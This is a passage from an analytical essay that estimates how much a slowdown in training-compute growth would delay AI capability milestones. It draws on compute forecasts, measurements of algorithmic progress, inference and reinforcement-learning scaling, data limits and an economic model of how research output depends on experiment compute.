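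| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between sequential steps of training | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Power is likely to be the first constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise number formats to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

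The study deliberately left open whether anyone would pay. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, goes further and predicts that training compute will probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, though investment is again the main uncertainty. It argues that current spending plans support the trend until at least 2028, and that revenue, if it keeps growing at its recent rate, could justify the spending after that.

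Chip supply may tighten sooner than the study suggests. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) expects that each year through 2027, the total area of AI chips produced will grow 1.65-fold and the chips will become 1.35-fold more efficient. After 2027, Dean expects limited factory capacity to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year, close to the 1.3-fold that one of Nesov's readers predicted once TSMC's spare capacity runs out. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, growth in the compute produced each year would fall from 2.2-fold to 1.7-fold.

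Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a similar path, with growth in the world's AI compute falling from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The forecast gives its totals in gigawatts. If its growth rates also refer to power, and chips become 1.28-fold more energy-efficient each year as in Epoch AI's long-run trend, computing capacity would still grow about 1.6-fold in 2031. According to an earlier draft of *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project has also lowered its forecast of worldwide AI compute by 2030, from the 435 gigawatts it predicted in 2025 to 300.

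### How long training can outgrow total compute

The largest training run can keep growing at the old rate for a while after growth in a lab's total compute slows. Edelman and Ho estimate that labs could maintain fivefold growth for another one or two years by using a larger share of their compute for training.

In Dean's scenario of very fast AI progress, the leading company uses about 20% of its compute for training runs and 35% for experiments at the end of 2027. Moving all the experiment compute to training would make training runs 2.75 times as large. If total compute were growing threefold a year, this would keep training compute growing fivefold a year for roughly two years. The company would probably stop much earlier, because continuing for the full two years would mean giving up all its experiments.

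A lab can also use more of each cluster. In a podcast for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman pointed out that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips while its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. Using the whole cluster would have increased the compute by a factor of 1.25 to 2.5, but a lab can only do this once.

Longer training runs provide another limited gain in compute. Extending a run from 3.5 months to Epoch AI's estimated limit of 8.6 months multiplies its compute by about 2.5, as much as eight months of growth at fourfold a year. Edelman expects labs to stop lengthening runs at three to six months, because they still have to refine a model and turn it into a product after the main run. Edelman expects training compute to grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year without longer runs.

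Edelman nevertheless expects a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The two predictions are compatible because 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which was released in 2025. Reaching it by the end of 2030 requires compute to grow about 2.6-fold a year.

Labs can also take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the world's stock to grow fourfold too. If price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, spending across the industry would have to rise 2.9-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that spending would reach $23 trillion in 2030, or roughly a fifth of the world's economic output.

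### Three paths for compute

The table compares three paths for the largest training runs, with compute in 2026 set to 1. On the gradual path, growth falls by the same proportion each year until it reaches twofold in 2030, and then stays there.

| Path | Growth in training compute | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | fourfold a year throughout | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Gradual easing | slows to twofold a year by 2030 | 9.5 | 45 | 181 |
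| Sharp drop | fourfold through 2028, then 1.4-fold | 16 | 31 | 61 |

*AI in 2030* supports the trend continuing, but only until 2030. Continuing at that rate into the 2030s would probably require AI to have dramatically sped up economic growth.

Gradual easing is close to what Edelman and Ho's argument implies, and to the average growth in OpenAI's July plan. Europe 2031 and the AI Futures Project also expect growth to slow gradually, though Europe 2031 expects it to fall below twofold a year by 2031. This path fits the evidence from late 2026 best, since the largest companies are still increasing their spending while financing and chip supply are getting tighter. Twofold annual growth in compute still requires spending to rise about 1.4-fold a year, so this isn't an especially pessimistic assumption about money.

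Nesov's forecast is the closest to a sharp drop, although he eventually settled on growth of about 1.55-fold a year. A credit crisis could cause such a drop, as could disappointing revenue just as the large projects planned for 2027 and 2028 are completed. Compute is higher in 2028 with a sharp drop than with gradual easing, and the two are level in 2029, so a milestone that arrives before 2029 would come sooner with the sharp drop. By 2032, training runs are only a third as large as they would be with gradual easing.

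## How much algorithmic progress makes up for if it keeps its pace

When compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, the annual growth factor for effective compute is divided by about 2.9. Better methods could make up the difference, but algorithmic progress would have to speed up from threefold to about 8.6-fold a year to keep effective compute growing twelvefold.

The optimistic case is less demanding. It assumes only that algorithmic progress continues at its old rate, even though labs have less compute than they would have had. If that rate is a, the slowdown factor is

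k = ln(4a) / ln(1.4a).

A higher rate of algorithmic progress makes k smaller, because compute then accounts for a smaller share of total progress. The delay therefore depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is hard to measure.

### How researchers estimate the rate

To measure algorithmic progress, some researchers choose a level of performance, list the AI models that reached it, and see how quickly the necessary training compute fell. Others fit a statistical model that predicts performance from training compute and release date. Either way, they need to know how much compute it took to train each AI model, and leading labs often keep that secret.

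Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a modified scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. A scaling law is a formula relating how well a model predicts the next word to the model's size and the amount of text it learns from. To account for better methods, they treated each unit of size and text as worth more every year, and fitted the rate of increase. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three.

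This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that turned language models into assistants and then into "reasoning" models. It also assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports an objection from Parker Whitfill, who argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, taken from a 2024 study.

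*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures progress with test scores instead of text prediction. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, it compares models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, where the methods and data are the same but training compute differs. The best models' scores were rising by 0.55 points a year, and about 0.3 points of that would have happened with constant compute. Those 0.3 points are equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given score sixfold each year.

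The result depends heavily on the model family. The first Llama models imply fivefold progress a year, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, and got ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

Epoch AI's February 2026 estimate of about tenfold a year is the newest overall figure in *AI software progress*, a list of its research that runs to September. It is one researcher's best guess after reviewing earlier estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The guess is higher than most of them partly because it covers all training compute, including the later stages. A simple comparison supports a lower number. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better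 on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this improvement would require two- to fivefold progress a year.

Other estimates are also lower. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold from time horizons, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Most central estimates for the best models fall between threefold and tenfold, but the evidence doesn't rule out twofold.

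### Catching up is easier than going first

The highest estimates measure a different quantity, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach that level. Between 2023 and 2025 this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. Considering other evidence too, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

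The results for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. At the level with the fastest decline, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. Grok 3 had probably used more compute than it needed. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that critics consider inefficient, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. The median is therefore the better number to use, though it still measures how quickly later models catch up to a level that others have already reached.

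Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. Estimates of a distilled model's training compute usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model. But distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it can't produce the first model at a new level of capability. If a lab's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation could let the lab match that model with much less compute, but not surpass it by using another 10²⁵ FLOP.

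Developers who are catching up also know the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how someone else achieved it. MIRI mentions one reason the frontier rate might instead be higher. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method could save an enormous amount of compute.

Forecasting when AGI will first arrive requires the frontier rate, because no existing model has the capabilities that define AGI. The catch-up rate is more useful for predicting how soon other developers could build AGI once one company had done so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which quotes a range of 3- to 60-fold, is closer to that second question because it discusses how governments could lose the ability to restrict advanced AI. For a forecast of AGI's first arrival, 16-fold is best treated as an optimistic extreme.

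### The slowdown factor at different rates

The table shows k when compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year. In the third column, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as long as before. In the last column, the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency increases by the same factor as the doubling time for compute.

| Algorithmic progress before the slowdown | k if it continues unchanged | k if it halves | k if it slows in proportion to compute |
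|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 2.02 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 3-fold a year | 1.73 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 6-fold a year | 1.49 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 10-fold a year | 1.40 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 16-fold a year | 1.34 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

If algorithmic progress stays at threefold a year, a capability gain that took a year before the slowdown takes about 21 months after it. That falls to 18 months at sixfold, 17 months at tenfold and 16 months at 16-fold. A slowdown starting in two years would delay a milestone otherwise four years away by 1.5 years at threefold progress, 1.0 at sixfold, 0.8 at tenfold and 0.7 at 16-fold.

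If algorithmic progress slows from threefold a year to 1.7-fold, which is half the rate on a log scale, the same milestone arrives 3.6 years late. If it slows in proportion to compute growth, to 1.3-fold a year, the delay is again 6.2 years.

Whether algorithmic progress keeps its pace matters much more than what that pace is. In the four-year example, the difference between threefold and 16-fold progress changes the result by about nine months, while halving algorithmic progress adds about two years at every rate in the table. The slowdown might not happen immediately. The commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* who expected AI progress to lag behind compute guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if labs stopped adding compute and staff.

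The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a rough check on the sixfold row. Fourfold growth in compute adds about 0.23 points a year on that scale, and 1.4-fold growth adds about 0.06. Better methods add another 0.3 a year in either case. Total progress would therefore continue at about two-thirds of its old speed, which is what a k of 1.5 means. The separate estimates from the three Llama families put k between 1.3 and 1.6, so k varies only modestly even though the estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

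A gentler slowdown would have a smaller effect. If compute growth fell only to twofold a year, as on the gradual path, k would eventually be 1.4 with threefold algorithmic progress and 1.2 with tenfold.

### Compute that the estimates leave out

These estimates all compare capabilities with training compute, in practice mostly pre-training compute. If models improve because labs use more compute elsewhere, the improvement looks like algorithmic progress. That would make the optimistic case too optimistic, since the other compute costs money too.

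Since 2024, labs have also used more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In RL, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Inference is running the finished model. Reasoning models need much more compute for inference because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

These changes coincided with rapid progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in the data of Ho and colleagues was a reasoning model. GPT-5 scored more than half a point higher than GPT-4.5, about a year's worth of normal progress, even though Epoch AI estimates it took less compute to train. That is a large algorithmic gain by the usual measure, which leaves out the large amount of compute GPT-5 uses on each answer.

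In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference accounts for most of the gain from reasoning models. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, RL added 6 percentage points when answers stayed the same length. Letting the model write up to 30 times as much added another 28. Longer answers therefore produced 82% of the improvement, but they make each use of the model up to 30 times as expensive.

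Ord also thinks that RL makes poor use of compute. His calculation, described in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), uses charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a math competition, 100 times more inference raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference. Labs could afford such increases while RL was a tiny part of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

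In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord thought in February 2026 that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it equalled pre-training compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected the contribution of extra compute to AI progress to roughly halve, slowing progress slightly in 2026 and appreciably from 2027 onwards. He didn't rule out labs finding a new way to use more compute.

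If compute became half as useful while algorithmic progress stayed at threefold, AI progress would slow by a factor of about 1.4 even without a plateau in spending. A plateau would raise the total slowdown, k, to about 2.0. The plateau's own effect would be a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.7, because labs would be losing growth in something less useful. Ord's prediction is therefore more a reason to expect later dates in general than to expect a larger delay from flat spending.

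Epoch AI replies that inference doesn't stay expensive, and estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI cautions that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true decline may be slower.

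This again measures catching up, so it doesn't show that the frontier will keep advancing, but it suggests that a company with a fixed inference budget could run its models longer on each problem every year. Part of the price decline comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to exclude both and finds that better algorithms account for a roughly threefold decline each year.

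Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because the OpenAI charts have only a few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and because RL methods have probably improved since then. In one comparison, at much smaller scales than o1, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in compute. These objections seem right, so Ord's analysis is better evidence about what made the first reasoning models good than about how much RL could achieve with several more years of work.

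The growth in inference also looks worse than it is because longer tasks cost more, just as a person who works for a week costs more than one who works for an hour. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable increases in inference. Redwood estimates that at their 50% time horizon the best models do a task for roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. At that price, companies have little financial reason to stop using longer chains of thought.

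Some of the measured algorithmic progress may also depend on growing spending on training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data, not new algorithms, accounts for most of that progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for RL. If those budgets also stopped growing, data might improve more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some methods work better at larger scales of training, so part of their measured benefit may depend on growth in compute.

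Nobody knows how much of the measured rate these omissions explain, but we can estimate their effect on k. Suppose the measured rate is tenfold a year and half of it, on a log scale, really comes from rising RL and inference compute. If that half slowed in proportion to training compute, k would be 2.1 instead of 1.4. If it stopped completely, k would be 2.5. The delay in the four-year example would be 2.2 years in the first case and 3.0 years in the second, instead of 0.8.

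### Running out of text

Labs may also find that extra pre-training compute is worth less once they run short of text. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this will happen sooner than people used to think, because labs now favour sparse models, which use only a small part of their network for each token. Sparse models make better use of compute but need more text. A model that uses one-eighth of its network at a time needs about three times as much text for each active parameter as one that uses all of it, and a model that uses one thirty-second needs about six times as much. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

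Nesov calculates that a very sparse model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion. Labs can repeat text about five times with little loss, and up to 15 times with some benefit, so 40 trillion tokens can substitute for about 200 trillion. The 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP model that he projects for 2028 would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. A lab would have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, which Nesov thinks probably wouldn't work well. He expects labs to use some of the compute for other things, such as training on video.

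Slower growth in compute would at least give labs longer to find or generate more data. In this calculation, the amount of text needed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year if compute grows fourfold a year, but only about every four years if compute grows 1.4-fold a year. However, Nesov expects natural text to run out around the time spending levels off, so the next 2,000-fold increase in compute would probably improve pre-training less than the last one did. A forecast that treats every increase in compute as equally useful would then predict AGI too early, whether or not methods continued to improve.

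### Whether reinforcement learning can fill the gap

Labs could rely less on text if RL taught models new abilities, but in 2025 Nesov thought it might mostly be drawing out abilities that models already had from pre-training. He cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was correct. Models trained with RL did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. More RL training didn't raise that number, and sometimes lowered it. In another experiment, researchers got improvements similar to those from RL by training a model on only 1,000 examples of worked reasoning.

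If this held in general, RL would make models more reliable without letting them solve problems they couldn't solve before, and its gains would end once it had brought out the abilities learned in pre-training. But the experiment used at most 450 training steps, and Nesov allowed that far more RL might create new abilities, as it did for AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

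The evidence from 2026 favours the more optimistic answer. Epoch AI wrote in February that scaling up RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's, and that labs had extended RL well beyond mathematics and coding. It also wrote that month that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data was the most likely explanation. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's overall capabilities index and set a record on its mathematics index, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 remained ahead in software engineering.

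This record makes it unlikely that RL can only refine what models have already learned. It is weaker evidence that progress would keep its pace on a flat budget, because labs were still rapidly expanding their total compute, including compute for RL, inference and experiments.

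## Whether algorithmic progress would slow along with compute

Labs found better methods while their compute was growing several-fold a year, so past algorithmic progress may be partly due to that growth. Slower compute growth could hold back new methods because some methods save much compute only in very large training runs, researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the same budget pays for both chips and researchers.

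### Methods that pay off at scale

Like most researchers who estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They leave testing this assumption to future work.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran such a test for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. According to an earlier estimate, better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they wanted to know which inventions were responsible. They trained a tiny language model with 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

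| Component | Newer version | Older version | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | before each block of the network | after each block | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding, which tracks word order | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, which lets the network learn non-linear patterns | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
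| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each adjustment | three common schedules compared | | under 1.05-fold |

Each of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined saving was smaller than the product of their individual savings. For four improvements made since 2017, that product is 3.55, but a model with none of the four needed only 1.33 times as much compute as a model with all of them.

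The big savings came from the Transformer, the network design nearly all language models have used since it appeared in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with its predecessor, the LSTM, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

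Another change that mattered more at scale was a correction to how labs divided compute between bigger models and more training text. An influential 2020 rule favoured model size too heavily, which wasted a larger share of compute as training runs grew. By 2023, correcting it reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7.

With the smaller improvements included, the total is 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and the corrected rule account for 88% of that on a log scale. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

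Switching to a Transformer saves compute at every size tested, and only the increase in that saving depends on larger training runs. So it doesn't follow that 88% of algorithmic progress would disappear if compute stopped growing. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates the two effects using numbers from an earlier version of the MIT paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the compute levels labs used, or 3.5-fold a year. It would have risen only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Keeping compute constant therefore roughly halves the rate of progress on a log scale.

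If half of a threefold rate of algorithmic progress depends on training compute in this way, k rises from 1.7 to 2.4. For a milestone four years away and a slowdown that starts in two years, the delay rises from 1.5 years to 2.9. This half would slow as soon as growth in training compute did, because it comes from using known methods in larger runs, not from discovering new ones.

Even the 155-fold figure comes almost entirely from one invention. The measured rate also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. The efficiency advantage of sparse Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore stay high for years without any new inventions.

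This evidence comes from very small experiments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their results for 2023 require extrapolating by a factor of more than 60,000. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's scaling rates were 25% larger or smaller, the 3,360-fold total could be from 485-fold to 36,000-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, and the study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

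Including newer methods might make scale look more important. The MIT researchers assumed that sparse models reduce the compute needed by a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰, with both savings increasing with scale. RL probably works better in larger models too, because a model that almost never solves a problem has few successes to learn from, but nobody has measured how the savings from RL change with scale.

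Some evidence also suggests that methods keep improving at a fixed scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, nearly the usual threefold, and all of it came after the Transformer. Growth in frontier training runs can't have produced this directly, since the target never changed. But catching up with an old model is easier than advancing the frontier, and many of the methods may have come from labs with plenty of compute for experiments.

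### A law for the supply of ideas

Experiments are the other main way that compute affects algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues describe their effect with a formula that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = c A^(1−b) E^L

Here A is software efficiency, E is experiment compute and c is a constant. L measures how strongly research output responds to experiment compute. Doubling a lab's experiment compute immediately doubles its rate of progress if L is 1, and raises it by 32% if L is 0.4. The parameter b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is positive, each 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

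Cunningham and colleagues note that ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies suggest the same is true of software and AI algorithms. When ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires ever more research.

To see how much more, divide the formula by A. Writing g for the growth rate of A on a log scale gives

g = c E^L / A^b.

For g to stay constant, E^L has to grow as fast as A^b. If G is the log growth rate of experiment compute, this means LG = bg, or

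g = (L/b) G.

In the long run, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute, and L/b is the constant of proportionality. If software efficiency has been growing threefold a year and experiment compute fourfold, L/b is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. When growth in experiment compute falls to 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress eventually falls to 1.3-fold a year. The growth rate of effective compute is then 4.1 times lower than before, which is the worst case in the earlier calculations.

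The historical record is consistent with this law but can't confirm it. Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a fairly steady exponential rate from 2018 to 2025. If algorithms also improved at a steady rate, compute might have driven the improvement, or algorithms might have improved just as fast with much less compute. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to see a leading lab go several years with little growth in compute.

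### How long the slowdown takes to arrive

When compute growth slows, a lab still has as many chips for experiments as before, so research initially continues at the same pace. Progress then slows as the lab's compute falls further below what it would have been with faster growth and the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Taking the logarithm of g = c E^L / A^b and differentiating gives

dg/dt = g(LG − bg).

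Before the slowdown, LG and bg are equal and g is constant. When G falls from ln 4 to ln 1.4, bg is suddenly the larger of the two, and g starts to decline. If r is ln 4 / ln 1.4, or about 4.12, the solution after t years is

g(t) / g(0) = 1 / [r − (r − 1) × 1.4^(−Lt)].

The pace of algorithmic progress halves after about 1.15/L years, which is 1.2 years if L is 1 and 2.9 years if L is 0.4. Adding up the progress over time gives the share of the no-slowdown gain that labs still achieve:

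share = ln[1 + r(1.4^(Lt) − 1)] / (Lt ln 4).

Neither result depends on the parameter b. The table shows what the results imply, using numbers calculated from the formula, not measured. The shares are shares of gains on a log scale.

| Years after the slowdown | Pace at L = 0.4 | Total gain kept at L = 0.4 | Pace at L = 1 | Total gain kept at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 74% | 40% | 58% |
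| 5 | 40% | 58% | 28% | 43% |
| 10 | 30% | 46% | 25% | 34% |

In every case the pace eventually approaches 24% of its old level, but at L = 0.4 it is still well above that after ten years.

Whitfill and colleagues leave this transition out of their forecast of time horizons. They argue that progress approaches its long-run rate with a half-life of months when compute is growing very quickly, and only slightly more slowly during a slowdown. By the formula, software efficiency's doubling time approaches its long-run value with a half-life of ln 2 / (LG) years. At fourfold growth, the half-life is 6 months if L is 1 and 15 months if L is 0.4. At 1.4-fold growth, the half-lives are 2.1 and 5.2 years. Ignoring the transition is therefore much less reasonable if spending goes flat than if compute growth slows moderately, and it makes the early part of the slowdown look too severe.

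The next table converts these results into delays, assuming that algorithmic progress was threefold a year before the slowdown. The row for two years of remaining progress matches the earlier example, in which the milestone is four years away and the slowdown starts in two years.

| Progress remaining when compute slows | Delay if algorithmic progress is unchanged | Delay at L = 0.4 | Delay at L = 1 | Delay if it slows at once in proportion |
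|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | 4.5 years | 6.2 years |
| 4 years | 2.9 years | 8.3 years | 10.6 years | 12.5 years |

At L = 0.4, the lag cuts the worst-case delay by half when two years of progress remain but by only a third when four years remain, so it matters most for people who expect AGI soon.

The scale effect would lengthen these delays. If half of algorithmic progress slows immediately with training compute and the other half follows the ideas law, the delay in the middle row becomes 4.5 years at L = 0.4 and 5.4 years at L = 1. In the calculation, growth in experiment compute drops to 1.4-fold immediately, but labs that keep using their old chips could have a few more years of faster growth, which would shorten the delays.

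A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years if labs stopped adding compute and staff. If experiment compute stops growing, the formula gives a halving time of 1/(L ln 4), or 0.72/L years. The commenter's guess then implies an L of 0.24 to 0.36, or somewhat less if the hiring freeze causes part of the slowdown. If compute instead grows 1.4-fold a year, the same values of L give a halving time of 3.2 to 4.8 years.

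The commenter argued partly that companies would learn to make better use of their existing staff and chips once they stopped expanding so quickly. The ideas law leaves out this effect. If the commenter is right about it, progress would slow less in the first few years than the law predicts, whatever the value of L.

### How much research depends on experiments

From past growth rates, we can infer something about L/b, which determines how much algorithmic progress eventually slows, but not L itself, which determines how long that takes. For example, fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency fit both L = 1 with b = 1.26 and L = 0.4 with b = 0.5.

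One way to estimate L is to ask researchers. The AI Futures Project drew on interviews and surveys for its model, which assumes that ten times as much experiment compute would produce about 2.5 times as much research effort, corresponding to an L of 0.4. The researchers' answers are opinions about a hypothetical change, from people who have mostly worked with rapidly growing compute, so they could easily be wrong in either direction.

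Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* gave some reasons why L might be well below 1. They thought abundant AI labour could learn more from the same compute by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales, and choosing projects that don't need large experiments, such as scaffolding (the software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks). Human researchers could do some of this too if chips became scarce. But the interviewees still expected the time needed for experiments to limit progress, even if labs had abundant AI labour.

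Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation can look modest in a small experiment and be transformative in a large one. An LSTM researcher limited to tiny training runs would have had much less reason to switch to the Transformer. If the best methods depend on scale, labs that save compute by running smaller experiments might keep finding small improvements but be more likely to miss the next large one.

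Company data might be more reliable than opinions, but so far the results are contradictory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily researchers can substitute for compute. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

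The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to researchers rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Above 1, labs can replace one input with the other fairly easily. At zero, they need the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. The basic version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that researchers could make up for much of the missing compute.

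Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute has been getting cheaper, but frontier models have been growing so fast that the cost of each such experiment has risen faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers can't make up for missing experiments at all.

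If the second version is right, the proportional slowdown that the ideas law predicts might never happen. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute used in its largest training run. If both slow to 1.4-fold growth a year, that ratio doesn't change, so slower compute growth wouldn't reduce the number of useful experiments.

This can't be tested with the data, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. They based that ratio on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. Whitfill and colleagues use a later Epoch AI estimate in which training was only a tenth of R&D compute, which would make research compute nine times training compute. A constant error of this size wouldn't bias the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over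 time could. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings. Neither elasticity is strong evidence for a particular value of L.

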